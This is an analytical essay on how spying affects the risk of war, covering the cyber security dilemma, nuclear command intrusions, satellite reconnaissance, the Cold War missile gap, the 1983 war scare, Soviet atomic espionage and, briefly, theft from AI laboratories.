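If state A's spies find a gap in state B's radar, A may be tempted to attack. But B may also catch the spies, and must then work out what they were doing. If B takes them for the start of an attack, it may strike first, even if A only wanted information.

### Why an intrusion looks like preparation for attack

This danger is greatest in computer networks. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) builds on the older idea of the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to protect itself makes its rivals feel less safe.

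Unlike a missile, which an army can build at home and aim later, a cyberattack that does serious damage usually has to fit one particular network, so the attacker must get inside long beforehand to study it. Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, took months if not years of reconnaissance and would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. A government that only wants the option of attacking therefore has to break in during peacetime. According to *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, Kello's (2017) review of Buchanan's book, American hackers entered Iran's air defence, transport and financial systems in case talks over its nuclear programme failed, while the United States was still trying to avoid a war.

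Governments also break into computers to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, responded to a group of Chinese hackers by breaking into five of the computers they worked from. It learned whom they planned to target next and what tools they would use, which helped it block them. But the Chinese would have had little reason to believe the intrusion was defensive.

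The victim often cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage, and spying can turn into sabotage. Some evidence suggests that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage and later became an attack.

The intruder also cannot easily reassure its target. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that if A tells B which networks it has entered, B can use the information to remove A from them. If A promises only to watch, B cannot check that A keeps the promise. This is a commitment problem, like the one a rising state faces when it promises to stay modest.

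### How alarming is a discovery?

Suppose that in the earlier dispute B has 0.4 of the territory in peace, and that fighting now is worth 0.3 to it. B then finds A's code in its military command network. If A opened a war by using the code, B's chance of winning would fall from 0.4 to 0.15, and war would be worth only 0.05 to B. B can prevent this by attacking first, and it gains from doing so if it thinks the chance that A is about to attack is above (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.4 − 0.05), or 29 percent.

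How much the discovery raises B's suspicion depends on how often A spies when it has no plan to attack. The table assumes that A would be in the network nine times in ten if it were planning an attack.

| | B's suspicion before the discovery | After, if A would be there half the time anyway | After, if A would be there one time in ten anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet relations | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Crisis | 20% | 31% | 69% |

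In quiet times B would not attack in either case. In a crisis, the same discovery raises B's suspicion above 29 percent. Constant spying may also be less alarming than occasional spying. If A is nearly always in B's networks, B learns little about A's plans by finding it there.

B could instead remove the intruder, which would also remove this reason to attack. But cleaning a network properly takes time, and leaders in a crisis may feel they have none. They are also more likely to find intruders during a crisis, because they search hardest then.

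Buchanan and Cunningham add that leaders may misjudge the threat. Anger makes people more willing to take risks, and an intrusion that specialists consider routine may shock a president who has never heard of one. However, leaders may decide that the threatened attack would do little damage, or that the dispute is not worth a war. A government that already wants to fight may use the intrusion to justify a war.

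A false alarm in 1998 shows how quickly officials can assume the worst. While the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered intruders in its military logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government had "assumed" Iraq was responsible (Acton 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The United States did not attack anyone over the intrusion, but it had misjudged who the intruders were and what they wanted.

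### Nuclear command systems

Mistakes could do the most harm in the systems that a state uses to control its nuclear weapons and detect an incoming attack. Acton explains that a rival has good defensive reasons to spy on these systems, since they could reveal preparations for a nuclear strike. They could also reveal where mobile missiles are, which would help the rival destroy those missiles.

If B finds spies in these systems, it has reason to worry that A might use the information to disarm it, even if B is sure that A is only collecting information. B usually cannot tell whether its camouflage has worked against satellites, but when it finds an intruder in its network, it knows that some of its defences have failed. B may also mistake the spying for an attack on the network itself, because analysing the code can take longer than the crisis allows.

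The effect of spying depends on which state is the target. Acton thinks that China or Russia might fear losing the ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might take spying on its early-warning system for the prelude to a nuclear attack. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

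A state could even raise a false alarm when nobody has broken in. If B believes that A's best attacks are undetectable, finding no sign of a break-in will not reassure it, and it may blame A when an ageing component fails.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people respond to this kind of vulnerability in a wargame with 580 players. They were split into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In one scenario, a rival stirred up an uprising in a border region, and in a more severe one it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly told some teams that the rival could probably cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons. They gave other teams the same power over the rival, and the remaining teams had either both the vulnerability and the power or neither.

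Teams that could get into their rival's system were more dangerous than vulnerable teams, because overconfidence in this access encouraged them to plan attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of being vulnerable did not create an immediate push to use nuclear weapons first. However, vulnerable teams sometimes gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch or relied on automation, which raises the risk of accidental use.

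One possible explanation is that using nuclear weapons first brings a government so much harm that it would do so only if it were almost certain it was about to lose them. Giving more officers the authority to launch does little immediate harm, so a government would need to be much less afraid to do it.

The threat in the wargame was unusually severe, so it is more reassuring that teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. But each team made only one move in each scenario and had no live opponent. The researchers also told teams that the rival could attack their systems, so the game did not test whether players would mistake espionage for an attack.

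Acton recommends that only a head of government be able to approve operations against another state's nuclear systems. Rivals could also promise to stay out of each other's. Neither could inspect the other to check, but each would be searching its own networks and could retaliate if it found an intruder.

### Two scares that did not become wars

In May 1927 British police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company that the government suspected of espionage, and Britain broke off diplomatic relations. Soviet fear of British spies grew into a brief but intense war scare. Britain was not preparing to invade, and no war followed. Stalin used the alarm against opponents in the Communist Party, and the two countries restored relations in 1929.

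On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which some had believed flew too high to hit, and captured its pilot. The United States first claimed it was a weather plane. Two weeks later a summit in Paris collapsed when President Eisenhower refused to apologize. American planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union, but neither side attacked the other.

Soviet radar had tracked U-2 flights since 1956, so Moscow already knew about the spying. But in 1960 it was able to bring a plane down, show the pilot to the world and catch the United States in a lie. The affair suggests that exposure can do more diplomatic damage than the intrusion. It is weak evidence about whether a government would mistake spying for an attack, since one unarmed plane could hardly have looked like the start of a war.

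### Spying as a tolerated contest

In an Engelsberg Ideas essay on intelligence and war, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that espionage can take the place of fighting. During the Cold War, American and Soviet intelligence officers developed unwritten "rules of the game" about which methods were acceptable. Each side sometimes knew about the other's covert operation but let the other deny it, because a public accusation would have created pressure to respond. Secret services could also carry messages between governments that could not risk being seen talking.

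Rovner concludes that a state's response to being spied on depends mainly on political relations. When these are stable, even if unfriendly, governments tolerate a good deal of spying. When they are bad, the same activity looks like preparation for war, especially if the spies are clumsy. He thinks it is only partly true that states mind spying less when it happens from far away, even though a satellite intrudes less than an agent. States have tried to shoot down observation balloons and reconnaissance aircraft, and China and Russia have tested weapons that destroy satellites.

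On this view, cyber espionage is one more intelligence contest. Rovner notes that the United States and China have accused each other of large-scale hacking for years, and that this has not led to a crisis or military escalation. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen likewise found that cyber operations had not led to escalation, but warned that new American policies on pre-emptive operations could change this.

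This record is reassuring about ordinary times but is weaker evidence about crises. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. Rovner accepts that leaders who are already mobilizing might take an intrusion as evidence that the enemy is about to attack, but he blames the mistrust between the two sides more than the technology. The table above fits both positions, since B's initial suspicion depends on relations between the two states, and the intrusion can still prompt it to attack.

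### When leaders look away

*Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models when this tolerance can last. Each of two states has a leader and an intelligence officer who spies on the other state. In every period, each officer chooses an effort x between 0 and 1. The officer gains x, and the other state's leader loses x and discovers the spying with probability x.

A leader who discovers the spying can expose it, which ends the game along with both sides' spying and their normal relations. The leader can instead ignore it and gain α, the value of what exposure would put at risk, such as trade. Leaders and officers both weight the next period by δ.

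The leader looks away as long as x is no higher than

α(1 − δ)/[δ(1 − α)].

An officer who stays at this limit can keep spying forever, while one who spies at full effort gains 1 before the leader ends the game. Staying at the limit is therefore worthwhile if δ ≤ α/(1 − α).

| Value of good relations (α) | Weight on next period (δ) | Most spying a leader tolerates | Officer's total gain from restraint | Does tolerance last? |
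|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 1.67 | Yes |

Tolerance breaks down in the second row because good relations are worth slightly less. The leader then allows so little spying that the officer prefers to take everything at once. The model implies that friendly states keep more of each other's secrets than hostile ones do, because they have more to lose from a scandal.

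Public opinion also affects tolerance. Suppose voters dislike the operation, so a leader incurs a small penalty of 0.02 whenever the other side catches the leader's officer. This penalty is enough to end tolerance in the first row. A public that admires its spies has the opposite effect, and bin Oslan and Johnson give Russia as an example.

Bin Oslan and Johnson apply the model to Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies. After an engineer at GE Aviation took sensitive material to China for a lecture, American investigators pursued Xu, who was caught in Belgium, extradited, and convicted in 2021. The United States did not break off trade with China, and they suggest that the trade was too valuable to give up. In their reading, the United States pursued Xu because he had been too greedy and careless to ignore.

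The case also shows that the model overstates the effects of exposure. The United States punished one officer without ending either country's spying. Both superpowers also kept spying after the U-2 incident, increasingly with satellites. The model also assumes that leaders cannot control their own officers, but Eisenhower had approved the U-2 flights himself.

The result in the third row, where tolerance fails because the players care more about the future, also depends on a questionable assumption. In the model, leaders gain α only in periods when they discover spying and look away, but they lose from the spying in every period. Trade, however, brings benefits whether or not anyone has just caught a spy. If leaders gained α in every period of normal relations, they would tolerate spying up to α/δ, and restraint would be worthwhile whenever α ≥ δ(1 − δ). Tolerance would then last in every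 row of the table, and caring more about the future would make it easier to sustain once δ is above one half.

Under either assumption, states tolerate spying only if good relations are worth something to them. In a crisis that value may collapse, because the two sides expect to lose their trade and cooperation anyway. Leaders then have less reason to tolerate spying just when they are most likely to mistake a spy for an attacker.

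### Has the tolerance held?

Governments have sometimes turned unwritten limits into explicit ones. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal intellectual property through computer networks to help its companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency found "lower volumes" of Chinese cyber activity than before the agreement, most of it aimed at defence contractors and at information technology and communications firms. Acton concludes that China had largely, but not perfectly, kept its promise. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage, which may be why the two countries were able to reach it.

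The "Typhoon" intrusions, hacking campaigns that the United States attributes to China, are a harder test. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* describes them as preparation to disrupt the civilian infrastructure that American forces depend on, and so delay or prevent their deployment in a crisis. If this is right, the United States has found in peacetime what Buchanan and Cunningham feared.

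It did not respond with military force. In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Harding (2025) reports that the United States has treated most cyberattacks as crimes or natural disasters. Harding and colleagues ran wargames to test whether policymakers would consider stronger responses, including military ones, if an attack killed people. They found dangerous confusion about how to respond.

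Up to the publication of that study in September 2025, the United States and China had tolerated discovered intrusions in the sense that they had not fought over them. It is too early to say the same of the period through 2026, partly because governments keep many of their responses secret. Restraint in peacetime also does not show what either government would do if it found the same code while its forces were mobilizing over Taiwan.

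## What does the historical and statistical record show?

Governments' tolerance of much peacetime spying does not show whether spying prevents wars. Satellites offer the best chance of testing this statistically because their launches, unlike agents and broken codes, are publicly recorded. Both superpowers began reporting launches to a United Nations registry in 1962, so researchers can work out roughly which states could watch others from space and when.

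### Satellites and serious disputes

Early and Gartzke studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, each with a potential aggressor and a potential target. They recorded whether either state had reconnaissance satellites and which pairs became involved in high-casualty militarized disputes. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so counting only the deadliest leaves out most border incidents and shows of force.

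A serious dispute between two states was significantly less likely if either had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. States with satellites were also less likely to be attacked in major disputes. Early and Gartzke report in their Lowy Institute article that this finding held after they controlled for power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries.

Their explanation depends on everyone knowing about the satellites. Human spying and hacking work only in secret, because a government that discovers them can keep the spy out or close the hole in its network. But a government cannot easily hide an army from a satellite, or disable the satellite without risking a war. An attacker therefore knows that its target will see the preparations. The target has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first. Secret knowledge, such as knowledge of the gap in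 B's radar, has the opposite effect, because it tempts the state that has it to attack.

This better explains how satellites could prevent a war when the target owns them than when the aggressor does, since satellites also help an attacker find things to hit. Early and Gartzke reply that this advantage is obvious and lasting, so the weaker side takes it into account and concedes more. In bargaining terms, the satellites move the range of possible deals in their owner's favour. If they are right, some of the extra peace comes from weaker states giving way.

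The states that owned these satellites may also have been safer for other reasons. For decades the satellites were expensive and only a handful of nations controlled them, according to *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021). No state had any in the first ten years of the data. The comparison is therefore largely between a few powerful states and everyone else. Controlling for power removes only part of this problem, because the first owners also had nuclear weapons, which discourage serious attacks. Prosperous countries also tend to suffer fewer battle deaths in wars, which would keep some of their disputes out of the high-casualty group.

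The evidence that satellites reduce conflict is weaker for international crises than for deadly disputes. Researchers tested whether satellites affect how often crises begin, how long they last and how violent they become, using United Nations satellite records for 1957 to 2017 and a database kept by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Satellites had no detectable effect on violence, and their effects on the frequency and length of crises depended greatly on the states' power and the distance between them.

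Both results could be right if satellites stop some quarrels from becoming crises. But the second result doesn't support the idea that satellites keep crises from turning deadly. The same research found that a state's security environment affects whether it acquires satellites. If states with dangerous rivals are the most likely to acquire them, a simple comparison makes satellites look worse for peace than they are. The power of the states that own satellites biases the comparison in the other direction, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

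### An invasion in full view

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the argument soon after its publication. In January 2022 Early and Gartzke wrote on the political science site Good Authority that satellites had made a surprise invasion impossible. Without surprise, Russia would need a much larger and riskier operation, which they thought might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They added that exposure does not always stop an aggressor.

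Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later. Writing for the news service 360info, Early and Gartzke replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as people commit crimes in front of security cameras. Their reply is fair, because one war cannot refute a claim about averages. But the invasion does show the limits of satellite images, which revealed the Russian army but not Putin's intentions. Many observers thought he was bluffing. Russian leaders also could not learn from images how hard Ukrainians would fight.

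Satellite images did help Ukraine once the war had started, by showing where Russian columns were heading. This made aggression less rewarding, but such help can prevent a war only if a potential aggressor expects it.

### The missile gap

The United States greatly overestimated Soviet missiles after making a similar mistake about bombers. In 1956 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 modern M-4 bombers, but U-2 spy planes photographed the main Soviet strategic airfields and found none. According to Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, this discovery did little to reduce military spending because members of Congress doubted figures whose source they could not see. The flights violated Soviet airspace, so President Eisenhower had kept them secret even from Congress.

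After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American fears turned to its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Air Force's high estimate leaked, and the "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that the agencies disagreed widely. The table compares their forecasts with the joint estimate of September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

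| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The new information came largely from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme. Each satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it parachuted down. The first twelve missions failed. The first pictures of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down a U-2 and ended U-2 flights over their country.

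Analysts learned from the Soviet test ranges what a missile complex looked like and searched for similar sites elsewhere. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected. The upper estimate of 25 launchers allowed for some they had missed.

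Corona was thus the kind of spying that can provide evidence of absence, even if it could not yet rule out every hidden site. But it did not make every threat look smaller, as the same estimate strongly supported the earlier view that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

### Why the United States kept building

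In the same month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended increasing the US force of ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles from 122 in mid-1961 to 507 by 1963, 1,137 by 1964 and 1,887 by 1967 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). McNamara (1963) told NATO ministers at the end of 1963 that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in two years. The country ended up with 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers and 656 Polaris launchers, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

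In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a later interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, McNamara recalled concluding within weeks of taking office in January 1961 that there was a gap in America's favour. He put the balance at about 6,000 American strategic warheads to 300 Soviet ones.

One reason to continue was that missiles took so long to build. McNamara said that an order took five to seven years to become a deployed force, so he had to compare it with a Soviet force that did not exist yet. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". Analysts could count existing launchers in Corona's 1961 satellite photographs, but not those Soviet leaders had yet to order. The joint estimate attributed the low number of Soviet launchers mainly to a cumbersome first missile and predicted rapid growth once a better one was ready.

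The size of the American force also depended on factors other than Soviet ICBMs. For 1965, McNamara's planners listed at least 1,200 Soviet targets. Of these, 800 were cities, airfields, air defences, naval bases and nuclear facilities, which would have been listed even if the Soviet Union had no long-range missiles. The planners also assumed that the Soviets would strike first. Of 3,440 American weapons on alert, they expected about 1,100 to reach their targets in a middling case and about 400 if everything went badly.

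A much smaller force might have been enough if the United States had wanted only to threaten retaliation. In January 1961 analysts told McNamara that the country could retaliate strongly even against threats far larger than any that intelligence indicated, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence" because he wanted to be able to destroy Soviet forces after an attack and feared that a smaller arsenal would do less to protect American allies.

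Domestic politics also favored a larger arms buildup. McNamara recalled constant pressure from Congress to buy more weapons. In the *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* (1961), an aide to Kennedy's military adviser wrote that military budgets "must be negotiated ones" and that any error had to be "on the conservative side".

The correction may still have limited the expansion. The armed services wanted 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, almost twice McNamara's number. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, objected to the cuts. McNamara could resist partly because he trusted intelligence to warn him in time. He told Kennedy that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up early enough to respond, since it could produce more Minuteman missiles in about 26 months. Satellites therefore reduced the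 need to buy every missile in advance. Nobody can say how many McNamara would have ordered if the old estimates had stood, and at least one White House official thought about 400 Minutemen would have been enough.

Muszyński-Sulima makes the stronger claim that Corona cooled the arms race and led the United States to reduce its arsenal. The supporting figures show American bombers falling from 1,100 to 800 between 1964 and 1965, but ICBMs rising from 860 to 935. The fall in bombers is also poor evidence, because McNamara's 1961 plan already called for retiring the ageing B-47s year by year as missiles replaced them.

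Satellite photographs also did not make American forecasts accurate. A 1964 American estimate suggested that Soviet leaders had decided against matching the American force because the United States would detect the attempt and respond. That prediction turned out to be wrong. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that American forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because they failed to recognize how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, when the official estimate had been at most 582. Both sides kept arming even after satellites had corrected the count.

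### Did knowing the truth make war less likely?

Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona ended serious American talk of preventive war. In the early 1950s some officers had wanted to attack before the Soviet Union became too strong, and accurate numbers weakened their case. But the numbers also showed that the Soviet Union was weak at that moment. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, one government paper argued that the United States should be prepared to start a general war with a first strike on a short list of Soviet long-range forces.

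Kennedy's government did not act on this. McNamara thought that a disarming strike was almost certainly infeasible, partly because the United States could not find Soviet submarines at sea, and that even a few surviving warheads would do unacceptable damage. Nuclear weapons made war so destructive that even a very large advantage was not worth using.

McNamara also worried that a Soviet leader who expected an American attack might fire his missiles first, because they stood on unprotected sites and could be destroyed. When a journalist told him that the Soviets were starting to protect their missile sites, McNamara replied "thank God". A state whose weapons have been located has less reason to fire first if those weapons can survive an attack.

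In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. The next year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians count the exposed Soviet weakness among his reasons. Clouds hid Cuba from a Corona satellite launched in late September 1962, but satellite pictures of Eastern Europe showed no major military preparations. According to Muszyński-Sulima, this helped Kennedy judge during the crisis that followed that the Soviets were not getting ready for a large war.

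The clearest benefit came later, when satellites made arms control possible without foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union at first disputed the legality of spying from space, but dropped its protests in 1963 after launching its own reconnaissance satellites. The SALT I agreements of 1972 let each side verify limits with "national technical means", which both understood to include satellites, and banned concealment that would prevent verification. SALT II, signed in 1979, also required some aircraft and missiles to have visible features that distinguished one type from another. Both states wanted the limits, so each agreed to make its weapons easier for the other to spy on.

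### RYaN and the scare of 1983

Soviet intelligence in the early 1980s shows how spying can strengthen the fear it should test. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence started a joint programme to find signs of an attack early enough for Moscow to respond. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

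Soviet officers in Western capitals had orders to watch for lights burning late in government offices, unusual numbers of parked cars, blood drives and the movements of senior officials. East German records from later in the programme list almost 300 indicators. Even if each had a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, the list would produce about three false signs a week.

The reporting made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then read the reports as confirmation.

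Other events in 1983 added to the tension. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month Soviet early-warning satellites reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. An American early-warning system had made the same error in the 1960s.

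In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in Poland and East Germany went on alert and, according to American records released in 2021, prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. An American intelligence general in Europe noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the Western alert level in response, and the Soviet alert passed after the exercise ended.

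Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. Nate Jones, who has collected many of the declassified documents, considers the danger real. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argues that there was no war scare over the exercise. He says Soviet commanders followed it much as they followed others, and RYaN was still at an early stage. American intelligence estimates in 1984 also doubted that Soviet leaders had expected an imminent attack.

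The alert is good evidence that part of the Soviet military took precautions, but nobody has found evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike. Armed forces often prepare for events their government does not expect. RYaN is therefore better evidence that a badly designed search can produce false alarms than that such alarms nearly caused a nuclear war.

Better-placed spies had a calming effect in the same period. Gordievsky's reports helped persuade British and American leaders that Soviet fear was real. On 18 November Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later claimed to have reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. Rupp had reason to exaggerate his importance, but an agent who could read NATO's plans was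 much more able to find that out than an officer counting lit windows.

### Why the record is hard to read

When spying prevents a war, it may leave no trace in the historical record. If Egypt really called off an attack in May 1967 because Israel had discovered the plan, a dataset would show that day as no different from any other day without a war. Intelligence failures, by contrast, such as the one over Iraq, lead to inquiries and memoirs. When successes do become public, the accounts often come from the agencies responsible, which have an interest in telling the story.

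States also choose whom to spy on. In the earlier illustration, where a secret weapon costs 0.1 and a war destroys 0.2, suppose that in half of all pairs the weapon is worth less than it costs, so no state builds it, spies or fights. In the other half it is worth 0.3, and A has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. The risk of war there is 8 percent, compared with 20 percent if A did not spy. A researcher who compared the two halves would find that every war happened where there was spying, and might conclude that spying causes war, even though it prevented more than half of the wars that would otherwise have happened.

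A second version of the illustration shows why uncertainty is hard to link to war. Without spying, B arms with probability 0.6 at any price that makes the weapon worth building. But the risk of war is 10 percent if the weapon costs 0.05 and 30 percent if it costs 0.15. A is equally unsure about B in both cases, so a measure of uncertainty would not predict which pair of states was more likely to fight, even though neither pair would fight if A could see B's arsenal.

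A better test would use changes in what states can see that the states did not choose. For example, the first twelve Corona missions failed partly through bad luck, which delayed the correction of the missile gap estimates, but this is only one case. Commercial satellite images, widely available since about 2000, are more promising because states that cannot afford their own satellites can also use them. A limited test by Early and Gartzke suggests that these images too reduce aggression.

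Their data, however, cover only about ten years of such pictures, and serious disputes are rare. If 100 hostile pairs of states each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious dispute every year, there would be one every ten years on average, or one every twenty if the pictures halved the risk. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because most pairs have nothing to fight about.

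## What changes when spies steal a technology as well as watch it?

American satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites helped the United States learn more about Soviet missiles but did not add to its own arsenal. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, sent home designs that Soviet engineers could build from. Such theft changes the balance of power, so it can create the kind of shift that states fight preventive wars over.

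### A rival that can copy

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states that bargain while a new military technology spreads. They assume that a state is at least as likely to acquire the technology after its rival has it as before, and usually more likely, because the state then knows that the technology works and can try to steal it.

Suppose A has a new weapon and B does not. A would win a war with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.5 once B has the weapon too. Fighting costs each side 0.1 a year, and both value next year at 0.9 of this year. B has the usual commitment problem of a rising state. If B's chance of getting the weapon each year is λ, A attacks when

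[0.9λ/(1 − 0.9)] × (0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2) > 1 − 0.8 + 0.1,

which means when λ is above one third. If B's scientists have a 20 percent chance each year working alone, A prefers to wait. If spies raise the chance to 40 percent, A prefers to fight.

Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Theft mainly makes the shift more likely. But A can act only on its estimate of B's chance of getting the weapon. If A knows nothing about the spies, it still thinks λ is 20 percent and waits, while B's real chance of having the weapon within three years has risen from 49 to 78 percent. If A finds the spies, it may arrest them and bring the chance back down, or it may conclude that B already has what it needs and attack.

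### What the Soviet Union took

The most valuable item that spies gave the Soviet Union was the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. The most important spies in the American bomb project were two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The design reached Moscow from two separate sources, which reassured Soviet officials that it was not American disinformation. Soviet engineers copied it for their first test on 29 August 1949. Spies also supplied methods of separating uranium, plans of an American plant, tiny samples of material and about 10,000 pages of technical documents.

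The stolen design undermined another American policy. The United States and its allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The simplest type of bomb needs a large amount of uranium-235, which would have been slow and expensive to extract from the Soviet Union's poorer ore. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had shown the Soviets how to turn plutonium into a bomb.

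Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet programme, put it at two to three years. Michael Gordin thinks it is unclear whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he agrees that the data spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more likely, because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, but his figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Soviet engineers also had the official account of the project that the United States published within a week of Hiroshima, which gave them a general guide to the problems they had to solve.

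### Why Truman did not strike

In a private note from June 1946, which Bas and Coe quote, President Harry Truman proposed stockpiling atomic bombs and using one "on Stalin". Senior officials seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman never ordered an attack.

One common explanation is that the war would have been too difficult. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and did not know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it with a limited strike. Another is that American leaders thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, or that the public would never support one. Bas and Coe think these explanations are incomplete, because the United States rebuilt its forces in about two years after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War. It could have done the same from 1946, which would have made an attack easier.

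American leaders apparently thought they had time. Intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. A government that expects several more years of monopoly has good reason to put off war and the expense of preparing for it. The estimates were wrong partly because the agencies did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. In the example's terms, theft had raised λ without raising the American estimate of it.

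Bas and Coe acknowledge that the model cannot establish that this is why Truman waited, because the costs alone may have been enough to stop him. Gordin, whose research they draw on, considers the lack of military preparation the most important reason. But if the expected date did matter, the Soviet Union was protected by the secrecy of the theft as well as by the time it saved, because an American government that knew what Moscow had received would have expected the bomb sooner.

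### Did an earlier Soviet bomb make war less likely?

Hall defended his spying, at the time and fifty years later, by appealing to the balance of power. On this view, a second nuclear power made the world safer because the United States could no longer use its monopoly to dominate others.

The main evidence against this view is the Korean War. Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter American intervention. By then the Communists had also won the civil war in China, and American troops had left South Korea. The United States intervened anyway, so if he was relying on the bomb, he was mistaken.

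If theft brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, it should have affected peace mainly between 1949 and about 1952. It is hard to find a war that the bomb prevented in those years. Without the theft, the United States would still have expected its monopoly to last until about 1953, so it would have had little reason to attack so early. The danger might have grown later, if American leaders had seen the date approaching and prepared for it, but that possibility is a guess and should count for less than the Korean War, which did happen. The evidence therefore leans towards the early bomb having done more harm than good, but only slightly, since Stalin might have approved the invasion without it.

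### What spies can take from an AI laboratory

Thieves can gain more from stealing software than from stealing a weapon design. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, while a stolen design is of little immediate use to a thief who lacks the materials or factories to build it. Model weights are more like code than like a design, although running a large model also takes many specialized chips.

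| What the thief takes | What it provides | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it, staff to adapt it |
| Training methods | A shorter route to similar models | Computing power, data, experienced staff |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Help in building computing power | Factories, suppliers, time |
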